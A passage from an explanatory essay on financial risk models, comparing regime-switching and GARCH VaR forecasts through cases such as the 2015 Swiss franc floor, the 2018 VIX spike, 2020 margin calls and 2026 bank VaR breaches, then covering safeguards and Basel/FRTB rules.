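VaR hardly changes, because the jump is rarer than one day in a hundred. ES nearly triples, but only because the analyst supplied the jump's probability and size from outside the data.

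Whether outsiders could have supplied them is disputed. Jean-Pierre Danthine, the SNB's vice-chairman, said the end of the floor had been "absolutely certain" and called market participants "narrow-minded" for describing the jump as unforeseeable; some had spoken of 300 standard deviations (*SNB's Danthine*, a Risk.net interview report). But knowing that a peg will end some day helps little with a one-day forecast, and the SNB worked to keep the date secret. Moser (2015), in *A new chapter in monetary policy implementation*, explains that the exit had to be "sudden and unexpected" to be effective, and that nobody should gain an information advantage.

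There were public signs of strain. The SNB had to intervene in December 2014 to hold the rate, and announced a negative interest rate on 18 December. *The discontinuation of the EUR/CHF minimum exchange rate in January 2015* (2017), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper, found from option prices that the floor lost some credibility as the rate approached 1.20. Break probabilities derived from options never went significantly above 50%, according to Central Banking's *BIS paper seeks hints that Swiss franc floor was about to break*, and one-month option prices could not predict the full range of outcomes. So a forecaster who looked beyond past returns might have known that the risk was substantial, but not the day or size of the move.

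The intraday overshoot may have had a different cause from the jump itself. Breedon and colleagues found that banks' trading algorithms added to price movements that new information did not explain, often by buying francs while the franc was rising. They speculate that the algorithms were automatically hedging options. Traders who sell options often have to buy more of a currency as it rises, which pushes it up further. They also found no significant change in the supply or cost of liquidity in other currency pairs.

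### Volatility funds on 5 February 2018

Automatic buying had a much clearer role on 5 February 2018. The S&P 500 fell by 4.2% that day, and the VIX, the index of volatility implied by option prices, rose by 20 points, its largest daily increase since the 1987 crash. BIS's *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018) estimates that the rise far exceeded the change in expected volatility, and traces much of the excess to a small group of exchange-traded products. *Is the tail wagging the dog?* (Maizels, 2018) points out that volatility in interest rates and currencies moved much less.

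The products promised investors a fixed multiple of the daily return on VIX futures, which are contracts on the future level of the index. Some offered twice the return. Inverse products offered the return multiplied by minus one, so they gained when volatility fell. The issuer had to trade at the end of every day to maintain the multiple. Let A be a product's assets, m its multiple and x the day's return on the futures.

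1. The product starts the day with an exposure of mA, which the price change turns into mA(1 + x).
2. Its assets are now A(1 + mx), so the exposure it needs for the next day is mA(1 + mx).
3. The issuer has to buy the difference, m(m − 1)Ax.

The purchase is 2Ax for both m = 2 and m = −1, so products that bet on opposite outcomes both have to buy when the futures rise. Leveraged and inverse products held about $4 billion at the end of 2017. If all of them had multiples of 2 or −1, a 1% rise in the futures would have required them to buy another $80 million of futures.

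These purchases also raise the price. If they push the futures up by a further k% for every 1% that the futures have risen, an initial rise of x₀ grows to

x = x₀ + kx, so x = x₀ / (1 − k).

A 20% rise becomes 40% when k is 0.5 and 100% when k is 0.8, which is enough to wipe out an inverse product. Because k grows with the assets in the products, the same news causes larger losses after a calm year in which investors have added money to them.

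Other traders knew the purchases were coming and began bidding up the futures around 15:30. At 16:08, 115,862 contracts changed hands within one minute, about a quarter of the market. One inverse product, known as XIV, lost 84% of its value, and its issuer closed it. The BIS also describes how the purchases could feed back into share prices, because dealers who sold VIX futures to the products hedged by selling S&P 500 futures. The timing supports this, since turning points in VIX futures came before those in share futures, but it does not show how much of the 4.2% fall came from hedging.

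A regime model would have worked tolerably well for the share index alone. In the two-regime example, the chance on a quiet evening of a fall of at least 4.2% the next day is about 1 in 2,900. An investor in XIV had a much worse problem, because the product's loss depended on how many other people owned similar products and how easily the market could absorb their trades, and neither was visible in its past returns. Those returns had come from a market in which the products were usually smaller. The number of VIX futures outstanding had more than tripled between 2011 and 2017.

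Claudio Borio, then head of the BIS's monetary and economic department, warned that the "illusion of permanent calm" can set the stage for some of the largest losses (Borio and Shin, 2018, in *BIS Quarterly Review, March 2018*). He also compared the day with 1987, when portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares as they fell, played a similar part (Central Bank News, 2018).

### When many traders use the same risk model

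Economists call risk endogenous when it comes from market participants reacting to one another and to prices. Danielsson makes a related distinction between perceived risk, which a model infers from past prices, and actual risk, which can build up while prices are calm. A hidden Markov model represents neither endogenous risk nor this distinction. Its transition probabilities do not depend on who owns which assets, and traders' responses to a forecast cannot change the regime.

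This leaves out the selling that a VaR limit can force. Suppose the one-day 1% VaR of a trader's position may not exceed a fixed sum, and the trader is at the limit on a quiet evening. If a 3% fall then raises the VaR in the two-regime example from 1.74% to 4.59%, the trader has to sell 61% of the holding. With the matched GARCH model, the trader has to sell 33% after the same fall.

Now let many traders use the same model and the same kind of limit. If news alone would make the index fall by x₀, and s(x) is the share of their holdings that the traders must sell after a fall of x, the total fall is

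x = x₀ + c s(x),

where c is the fall that would follow if they sold everything. The table sets c at 2 percentage points and assumes that the traders recalculate their VaR during the day.

| Fall due to news alone | Total fall, two-regime model | Total fall, matched GARCH |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 1.5% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 3.0% | 4.2% | 3.9% |

Under the regime model, selling adds almost nothing to a 1% fall but nearly doubles a 1.5% fall. After the larger fall, the first sales push the index into the range where each further loss sharply raises the probability of turbulence, and the selling stops only when the VaR is close to its ceiling. GARCH responds more evenly. The size of these effects depends entirely on c, which nobody knows in advance, but the threshold comes from the shape of the filter.

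The forecast also changes the data that later analysts will use. A fall of 1.5% would have left the filtered probability of turbulence at 5%, but the fall of 2.7% raises it to 83%. Analysts who fit the model afterwards will find that turbulence began that day, so the traders who sold will seem to have detected it.

A risk measure is procyclical if it encourages risk-taking in calm markets and forces people to reduce risk in turbulent ones. Detecting a regime change quickly makes a risk measure more procyclical. The slow historical simulation that worked badly for US banks in 2007 and 2008 would have forced very little selling in the first weeks of a crisis. A faster model makes an individual firm safer, but the market may be safer if some firms don't use one.

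### Margin calls in March 2020

Clearing houses pass on their risk forecasts to thousands of firms at once through the margin they require. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a contract and guarantees payment to both. It collects variation margin, which covers losses that have already happened and depends only on prices. It also collects initial margin to cover the losses it might suffer in closing out a member's positions after a default, and it calculates this amount with a model, often a VaR model.

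*Review of margining practices* (BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO, 2022), by the Basel Committee and two other international standard setters, examines margin during the "dash for cash" of March and April 2020. An earlier version of the review found that margin calls rose broadly and quickly across the financial system in March, according to Markets Media's *Global standard setters consult on margin practices* (2021). Initial margin increased overall on centrally cleared contracts but stayed relatively stable on contracts outside clearing houses. Both kinds of contract faced the same market turbulence, so the difference suggests that the design of margin models strongly affected how much cash firms had to find.

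In the two-regime example, suppose a clearing house sets initial margin at the one-day 1% VaR, and a fund holds index futures worth $100 million when the index falls by 3%. The fund owes $3 million in variation margin, and its initial margin rises from $1.74 million to $4.45 million. It has to find $5.7 million in all, nearly half of it because of the revised forecast. The clearing house passes variation margin from losers to winners, which keeps the cash in circulation, but it collects the extra initial margin from both sides and holds it. A firm without enough cash has to sell something or close its position, usually while others are doing the same.

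The margin models were not necessarily wrong. If the market really had become more dangerous, higher margin protected the clearing house. It is also impossible to tell from higher margin calls alone how many firms sold assets to meet them. The standard setters have concentrated on making margin easier to foresee, and BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO (2025) published final reports with proposals on transparency and on the predictability of requirements.

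Bank VaRs in 2020 show a slower kind of procyclicality. Bank of America had seven exceptions in the first quarter (*Bank of America, BNY Mellon incur VAR breaches*), when an accurate 1% VaR would have produced fewer than one on average. Its average VaR kept rising after the worst had passed, to $81 million in the second quarter and $109 million in the third, compared with $34 million a year before. It rose because the bank had by then added the first quarter's turmoil to its model's data (*Factoring in Covid turmoil amped Bank of America's VAR in Q3*).

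### Bank exceptions in 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley all had losses above their VaR. *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* (Walker, 2026) reports that Goldman fared worst and links the quarter to the Middle East crisis and energy markets. In the third quarter, exceptions at US banks more than doubled, and Bank of America and Goldman had to apply higher multipliers when converting VaR into required capital (Buttle, 2026, *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*).

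Bank of America (2026) reports three exceptions in the first half of the year, one of them in the second quarter. An accurate 1% VaR would produce three or more exceptions in half a year about 13% of the time, so these figures alone don't show that the model is faulty.

Bank of America's higher multiplier implies that more exceptions followed, since an increase usually takes five within 250 trading days. *Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4* names Goldman, BNY and Citizens as the only three US banks with exceptions in the last quarter of 2025. If regulators count the same days as the filing does, Bank of America must therefore have had at least two more between July and September.

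A bank can make money on a day with an exception, because the backtest uses only a subset of its trading-related revenue. Bank of America's total trading-related revenue was positive on every trading day of the first half of 2026, including the three days with exceptions. Goldman also earned its second-highest quarterly revenue ever in the three months that raised its multiplier, with equities trading revenue up 72%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. banks post mixed Q3 results* (2026).

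Exceptions may also have "more than doubled" from a low starting point, because bank VaRs are usually too high in calm periods. In one third quarter since the pandemic began, 34 banks had nine exceptions between them (*Goldman chalks up highest VAR breach since pandemic*), whereas accurate 1% VaRs would have produced about 21. If the second quarter of 2026 was similarly quiet, exceptions could double without exceeding the intended 1% rate.

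The size of an exception can be more informative than the number of exceptions. One of those nine exceptions was a Goldman loss of 258% of its VaR. Under a normal distribution with zero mean, that is six standard deviations and should happen about once in four million years. In the two-regime example, the chance of an equally large overshoot after a quiet evening is about 1 in 4,100.

Nothing links the 2026 exceptions to regime-switching models. Bank of America says its VaR depends on "a limited historical window", a weakness of most methods that suggests historical simulation more than a hidden-regime model. It is also unclear whether the VaRs were low by recent standards. *Equity VAR at top US banks hits highest level since 2020* (Buttle, 2026) reported in August that the equity component had risen sharply at Goldman, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan. Risk.net tagged its third-quarter report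 with interest rate volatility, so the later exceptions may have come from a different part of the banks' portfolios. Larger positions could also have raised the equity VaR without any change in the market.

### The dispute over margin models

Clearing houses have been replacing older margin methods with models based on VaR. The new models ease "cliff effects", or abrupt jumps in margin, but the banks that clear trades for clients call them less predictable and say they tend to set margin too low (Clancy (2026), *Clearing banks pick holes in VAR-based CCP margin models*). These banks have an interest in both complaints, because if margin jumps without warning, they have to find cash for the clearing house before their clients have paid, and if margin is too low, they may have to cover a defaulting client's losses.

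A model that starts from a calm market will inevitably set margin too low sometimes. In the two-regime example, a margin of 1.74% falls $1.26 million short on a $100 million position when the index drops by 3%. A constant margin of 3.29%, the long-run VaR, would have covered that loss and not risen afterwards. But clients would have to post nearly twice as much on quiet days, and the margin would still be too low in turbulence.

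A clearing house that adopted a regime model with normally distributed emissions might reintroduce the cliff. After a quiet evening, the next VaR depends on the size of the fall as follows.

| Fall | Two-regime model | Matched GARCH |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.79% | 2.03% |
| 1.5% | 2.07% | 2.21% |
| 2.0% | 3.29% | 2.45% |
| 2.5% | 4.29% | 2.72% |
| 3.0% | 4.59% | 3.02% |

The margin is 1.2 percentage points higher after a 2.0% fall than after a 1.5% fall in the regime model, and 0.24 points higher in GARCH. A member would need the clearing house's parameters and its filtered probability from the evening before to predict the jump.

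Many clearing houses limit how fast and how far initial margin can rise, according to The Asian Banker's *BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO analyse margining dynamics in centrally cleared commodities markets*, an account of the turmoil after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Such a limit eases one of the banks' complaints but worsens the other. If margin in the two-regime example could rise by at most a quarter each day, it would be 2.18% on the evening after the 3% fall. The next day's loss would have a 13% chance of exceeding the margin, instead of 1%, and the margin would need five days to catch up with the forecast. The 2022 turmoil also exceeded some of the largest shocks in the scenarios that some clearing houses used to size their default funds.

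## Ways to limit the damage from a wrong regime model

A limit on how fast margin can rise reduces the effect of a forecast but does not make the forecast more accurate. Other safeguards check the model for errors, or set capital by a rule that depends less on the model. The safeguards that protect against the most errors tend to be expensive in calm markets.

### Checking residuals within each regime

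If an analyst divides each return by its regime's standard deviation, the results should look like draws from the assumed emission distribution. Since the regimes are hidden, the analyst has to assign each day to its more probable regime or split it between the regimes according to their smoothed probabilities.

If calm returns follow a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom but the analyst assumes they are normal, the fitted model will tend to label the largest calm returns as turbulent. This removes them from the set the analyst is checking and could hide evidence that the assumption is wrong. The check still works in the two-regime example. Removing every calm return larger than 3.1% in either direction leaves a kurtosis of 4.9, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, and with 2,000 calm days the standard error is only about 0.1.

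The same residuals can reveal volatility clustering within a regime, as they did in Klaassen's exchange rates. They are much less useful for checking how long regimes last, because ten years of data contain only about 20 turbulent spells. Residual checks also cannot detect a regime that is missing from the sample.

### Allowing for uncertain parameters

Ardia and colleagues found that averaging over uncertain parameters improved tail forecasts with or without regimes. How much the averaging raises a forecast depends mainly on how many turbulent days the analyst has seen. Suppose the regimes are observed, the average squared return on n turbulent days is 4 (in squared percentage points), and the analyst starts with a flat prior on the logarithm of the standard deviation. The predictive distribution for another turbulent day is then a t distribution with n degrees of freedom and a scale of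 2.0%.

| Turbulent days in the sample | 1% VaR for a turbulent day |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.53% |
| 50 | 4.81% |
| 500 | 4.67% |
| Standard deviation known exactly | 4.65% |

Adjusting for parameter uncertainty helps a forecaster whose data include little turbulence. It does almost nothing about misspecification, because more data only makes the analyst more certain of the pseudo-true parameter. Fitting a single normal distribution to ten years of returns from the two-regime example gives a long-run VaR of 2.54%. The adjustment raises that by less than 0.01 percentage points, but the correct figure is 3.29%.

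### Comparing and averaging models

Another approach is to run several models and see how far apart their forecasts are. In *Model Risk of Risk Models*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014) divide the highest of six VaR forecasts for the same day by the lowest. They use the six methods that Danielsson later applied to the Swiss franc, each estimated on 1,000 days. If all the methods were equally good, the ratio should be close to 1. The table gives their results for the S&P 500. The last column uses the measure that the Basel Committee proposed in 2013, a 97.5% ES estimated from overlapping ten-day returns.

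| Period | Highest ratio, 99% VaR | Highest ratio, 97.5% ES |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 crash | 9.52 | 11.84 |
| 1990–91 recession | 2.06 | 9.80 |
| 1998 hedge fund crisis | 4.73 | 4.94 |
| 2001 recession | 2.02 | 5.08 |
| 2007–09 recession | 6.74 | 9.46 |
| Average of all days, 1974–2012 | 1.76 | 2.63 |

For VaR, the methods roughly agreed in ordinary recessions and diverged when markets were in turmoil. They disagreed more about ES, mostly because the overlapping returns count each extreme day ten times; replacing VaR with ES added little. The working paper says that market uncertainty causes the disagreement, but it shows only that the VIX helps predict the ratio. The abstract of the journal version, *Model risk of risk models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2016), makes the weaker claim that disagreement increases with uncertainty.

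One bad fit can also distort the ratio of the highest to the lowest forecast. Danielsson and colleagues report that GARCH with t tails sometimes failed to converge, or gave degrees of freedom just above two, which raised its VaR.

None of the six methods has hidden regimes, but the gap between the two-regime model and its matched GARCH also widens after a loss. The ratio of their VaRs is 1.12 on the quiet evening, 1.52 after the 3% fall and 1.76 after a 10% fall. So disagreement mostly appears after the loss, when it is too late to prepare. The Swiss franc was an exception. The day before the floor ended, the highest of the six VaRs was already almost nine times the lowest, because the slower methods still gave weight to data from the years before the floor. Investigating that gap would have revealed the peg.

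An analyst who can't decide between models can average their predictive distributions. After the 3% fall, giving the regime model and the GARCH model equal weight produces a VaR of 4.07%, between their separate forecasts of 4.59% and 3.02%. If the regime model is right, losses will exceed the averaged VaR 1.9% of the time instead of 1%. If GARCH is right, they will exceed it about 0.1% of the time. Averaging makes the worst mistake smaller, but it doesn't correct an error that all the models share. For example, models fitted to the floor years would all have ruled out a 15% fall in the euro.

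### When to refit

Alswaidan and colleagues recommend refitting periodically when regimes drift, and limit their model to periods that stay stable after the fit. Refitting corrects outdated parameters, but the new estimates also have errors, and a short window can contain no days from one of the regimes. In the two-regime example, about 6.6% of 250-day windows contain no turbulent day. The figure falls to about 0.5% for 500-day windows and about 1 in 29,000 for 1,000-day windows. An analyst who refits on a window without turbulence will set the VaR at about 1.63%, and losses will exceed it on one turbulent day in five.

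A new fit also looks better than the old one even when the market has not changed, because it has adapted to the noise in the latest data. The two-regime model has four parameters. If the old estimates came from an earlier sample of the same length, refitting raises the log-likelihood of the new sample by about 4 points on average. An analyst can allow for this by keeping the old parameters unless the gain is larger than chance would explain. With a threshold of 9.5 points, the analyst would replace them needlessly about one time in twenty when the market has not changed.

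Such a threshold delays the response to real changes, and a slow drift may stay below it at every review. Longer windows have the same drawback. The choice depends on which error would be worse, and for rare losses that is usually letting the last crisis drop out of the estimates.

### Capital as if turbulence were certain

A regulator can avoid having to estimate the regime by always requiring enough capital for the turbulent regime. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of an index fund, sets its capital equal to the one-day 1% VaR, and pays 10% a year for that capital. The table compares capital based on the filtered forecast with capital based on a turbulent market, before and after the 3% fall.

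| | Filtered forecast | Turbulence assumed certain |
|---|---|---|
| Capital on the quiet evening | $1.74 million | $4.65 million |
| Chance that the next day's loss exceeds it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,100 |
| Cost of that capital over a calm year | $174,000 | $465,000 |
| Capital required after the fall | $4.45 million | $4.51 million |
| New capital needed, including the loss | $5.71 million | $2.86 million |

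In calm times the fixed rule costs an extra $291,000 a year, or 0.29% of the position. A bank that earns less than that on the position will close it. If the bank's capital is fixed, on a quiet evening it could hold only 37% as much of the fund as it could under the filtered forecast.

After the fall, the fixed rule halves the bank's capital shortfall. A shortfall remains because the loss has used up $3 million of capital and the requirement is almost unchanged. The bank must still sell shares or raise money unless its supervisor lets it operate below the requirement for a while.

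If capital is calculated as though the market were certain to be turbulent, errors in the filtered probabilities and the estimated persistence no longer affect it, but errors in the spread and shape of turbulent returns still do. If turbulent returns follow a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, losses exceed $4.65 million on 1.5% of turbulent days instead of 1%.

Bank rules have moved towards this approach. The original rules used an ordinary VaR. After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee added a stressed VaR, calculated from a year of severe losses. The revised standard replaces both with a stressed ES. Leaving aside multipliers and the 60-day averaging of VaR, the 3% fall would raise required capital per dollar held by 164% under the original rules, by 45% with the stressed VaR added, and not at all under a fully stressed measure.

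Banks often lack old data for some of the prices that affect their portfolios. The Basel formula therefore calculates ES in the stress period from a reduced set of risk factors and scales it up:

ES = ES(reduced set, stress period) × ES(full set, now) / ES(reduced set, now).

Current volatility appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the scaling factor, so most of it cancels. It would not cancel if only the omitted factors became volatile.

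Danielsson and colleagues object to calibrating on the worst period because models disagree most then, and the rule carries that disagreement into calm years, when it would otherwise be small. Their highest ratios probably overstate the problem for the final rule, since they come from single days and the Basel stress period lasts a year. But two banks with the same portfolio could still report quite different stressed figures. The approach also assumes that the next crisis will be no worse than the chosen one, so a stress period selected in early 2007 would have missed most of the losses that followed.

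### Multipliers, corrections and floors

Regulators also multiply the model's output by a safety factor. Under the older Basel rules, capital is at least three times the ten-day VaR, which banks usually calculate as √10 times the one-day figure. The minimum is therefore about 9.5 times the one-day VaR, which covers moderate errors of any kind, including ones nobody anticipated.

A multiplier works badly when the VaR is close to zero. On the eve of the Swiss announcement, the normal GARCH VaR of 0.17% would have implied capital of 1.6%, against a loss of 14.4%. Historical simulation would have implied 13.3%, which was nearly enough. At one of the five US banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied, the average VaR during the crisis was only 8% of the loss the bank exceeded on one day in a hundred. Three times its ten-day VaR would not have covered one loss of that size.

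The multiplier rises with the number of exceptions, from 3 to at most 4 under the older rules and from 1.5 to at most 2 under the revised standard. The maximum increase is a third in both cases, which cannot offset an error that halves the VaR, like the one in JPMorgan's spreadsheet. The increase also comes after the losses and makes the capital requirement more procyclical.

*Risk models-at-risk* (Boucher, Danielsson and colleagues, 2014) proposes a statistical correction to imperfect risk forecasts, based on past outcomes. In a simple version, a bank that had used a one-regime normal VaR of 2.54% in the two-regime example would see losses exceed the VaR twice as often as intended, and would multiply it by 1.3. This corrects the long-run rate of exceptions but not their timing, because losses would still exceed the VaR on 5% of turbulent days. The correction can also go wrong after a calm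 period. US banks' VaRs were far too high before 2007, so a version that allowed reductions would have lowered them just before the crisis.

A 2013 EU regulation gave clearing houses three ways to limit the procyclicality of margin. They could add a 25% buffer and release it when margin rose sharply, give stressed data a weight of at least 25%, or apply a floor based on ten years of volatility. The table applies simplified versions to the two-regime example, with the long-run VaR as the floor.

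| Margin rule | Quiet evening | After the 3% fall | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered VaR only | 1.74% | 4.59% | 2.85 points |
| 25% buffer, then released | 2.18% | 4.59% | 2.41 points |
| 25% weight on turbulence | 2.47% | 4.61% | 2.14 points |
| Floor at the long-run VaR | 3.29% | 4.59% | 1.30 points |
| Turbulence assumed certain | 4.65% | 4.65% | none |

Of the three options, only the floor would have covered the fall itself, but it also nearly doubles what clients must post on quiet days. A floor based on past volatility protects against a model that stops accounting for past turbulence too soon, but not against turbulence unlike any in the past ten years.

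### Scenarios for regimes that have never occurred

A scenario test calculates what a firm would lose in a specified event, without estimating how likely the event is. It is the only one of these safeguards that can cover a regime missing from the data. In 2014, a currency broker could have asked what would happen if the Swiss floor ended and the euro fell by 15% against the franc. It could also have calculated how large a fall would wipe out its clients' deposits, which is 2% at a leverage of 50 to 1.

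Choosing the scenario and acting on the result are difficult. UBS discarded severe settings before the crisis because they looked unrealistic. A rule can also exclude a regime by assumption. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) multiplies governments' default probability by zero in internal models for the default charge on banks' trading positions, to match the standardised approach.

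In the United States, the Federal Reserve sets the scenarios for large banks' stress tests and uses the results to set part of their capital requirements. It changed the procedure on 30 September 2026, partly, it said, to make those requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). It will now average results over two years and invite comments on its scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

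Averaging smooths out noise in the test but also delays the effect of a real change. If a bank's projected loss rises from 2% of its assets to 4%, its requirement reflects the 3% average in the first year. Publishing the scenarios and models for comment may expose mistakes but also help banks to hold risks that the scenarios leave out.

### The rules in late 2026

The Basel Committee adopted its revised market-risk standard, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), in 2016 and finished amending it in 2019. Banks can use a standardised approach, in which regulators set the risk weights, or their own models if they have permission. Countries agreed to apply the standard by 2022, but several major ones still do not.

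| Jurisdiction | Status of the revised standard |
|---|---|
| Canada, Japan | In force |
| EU | From 1 January 2027, with three years of relief |
| UK | Standardised approach expected from 2027, internal models from 2028 |
| US | Proposed again in March 2026, not yet final |

The EU and UK dates come from the European Commission. According to its *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, the relief measures it adopted on 4 June 2026 take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. They include an optional, bank-specific multiplier for any bank whose capital requirement would otherwise rise. The multiplier is recalibrated every three months based on the approach the bank uses now. For a bank that now uses VaR, this calibration could restore some of the sensitivity to recent volatility that a stressed ES removes.

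Banks may also run their internal models weekly instead of daily. That would severely weaken a filtered forecast, which needs each day's return, but it matters less for a stressed measure, which changes mainly when the bank's positions do. A third change concerns a test that compares the profits and losses in a desk's risk model with those from its actual valuations. Failing the test will no longer affect capital during the three years. The test can reveal risks that a model leaves out, and such omissions were a large part of the problem at UBS. However, the Commission says that desks also fail for reasons unrelated to a bad model.

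US agencies published their new proposal on 19 March 2026 and took comments until 18 June. They expected overall capital in the banking system to fall modestly (Federal Reserve, 2026). The law firm Debevoise (2026) says the proposal includes a market-risk rule that builds on the FRTB. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed expected to finalise the capital rules shortly but gave no date (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

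At a bank that uses the standardised approach, a wrong regime model can still distort trading limits and internal decisions, but it no longer sets the capital requirement for market risk. Few banks may end up using internal models under the new standard. UBS and Bank of Montreal, which already apply it, both chose the standardised approach (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the EU's relief has done little to persuade banks to use internal models. The Commission planned to start work on permanent changes later in the year (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*).

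US guidance on the models themselves changed on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaces a 2011 letter, SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws that regulator's earlier guidance. The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers most of the statistical safeguards, including comparison with other models, backtesting, recalibration and manual adjustments known as overlays. It also recommends that banks consider the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions, which is the weakness of averaging models.

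The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic from its definition of a model. JPMorgan's 2012 VaR model would presumably still count because it applied statistical theory, but the costly mistake was in simple spreadsheet arithmetic.

### Whether rules should respond to the regime

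The case for responsive rules is that capital requirements should rise when losses are likely to be larger. A bank that must hold the same capital against a share in calm and turbulent markets has no regulatory reason to reduce its holding when the danger rises. It also pays to hold capital that it doesn't need most of the time. The US banks whose VaRs barely moved in 2007 and 2008 are an example of a measure responding too slowly.

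Danielsson and colleagues argue that crises are too rare to estimate and that standard models ignore endogenous risk. In the 2014 column *Model risk and the implications for risk management*, Danielsson, James and colleagues warn policymakers against relying solely on such models. Another objection is that responsive rules are procyclical.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing sensitivity to a bank's positions with sensitivity to current market conditions. The European Commission defends the FRTB by arguing that it makes capital reflect actual market risks more accurately. Under a stressed ES, a bank that doubles its position doubles its capital requirement, whether or not the market is calm today. A regulator can therefore want capital to depend closely on what banks hold and very little on an estimated regime.

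The right answer also depends on who holds the money. A clearing house may have to close out a defaulting member's positions within days, so it needs margin that covers the losses likely this week. A bank's capital has to last through a crisis, when raising more would be difficult, and this favours setting it in advance. Danielsson and colleagues accept that models which fail in crises can still be useful for a firm's day-to-day risk management, but they criticise using the same models for capital and system-wide stability.

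With that division, a trader's day-to-day VaR limit can still force sales even if the bank's capital requirement per dollar has not changed.
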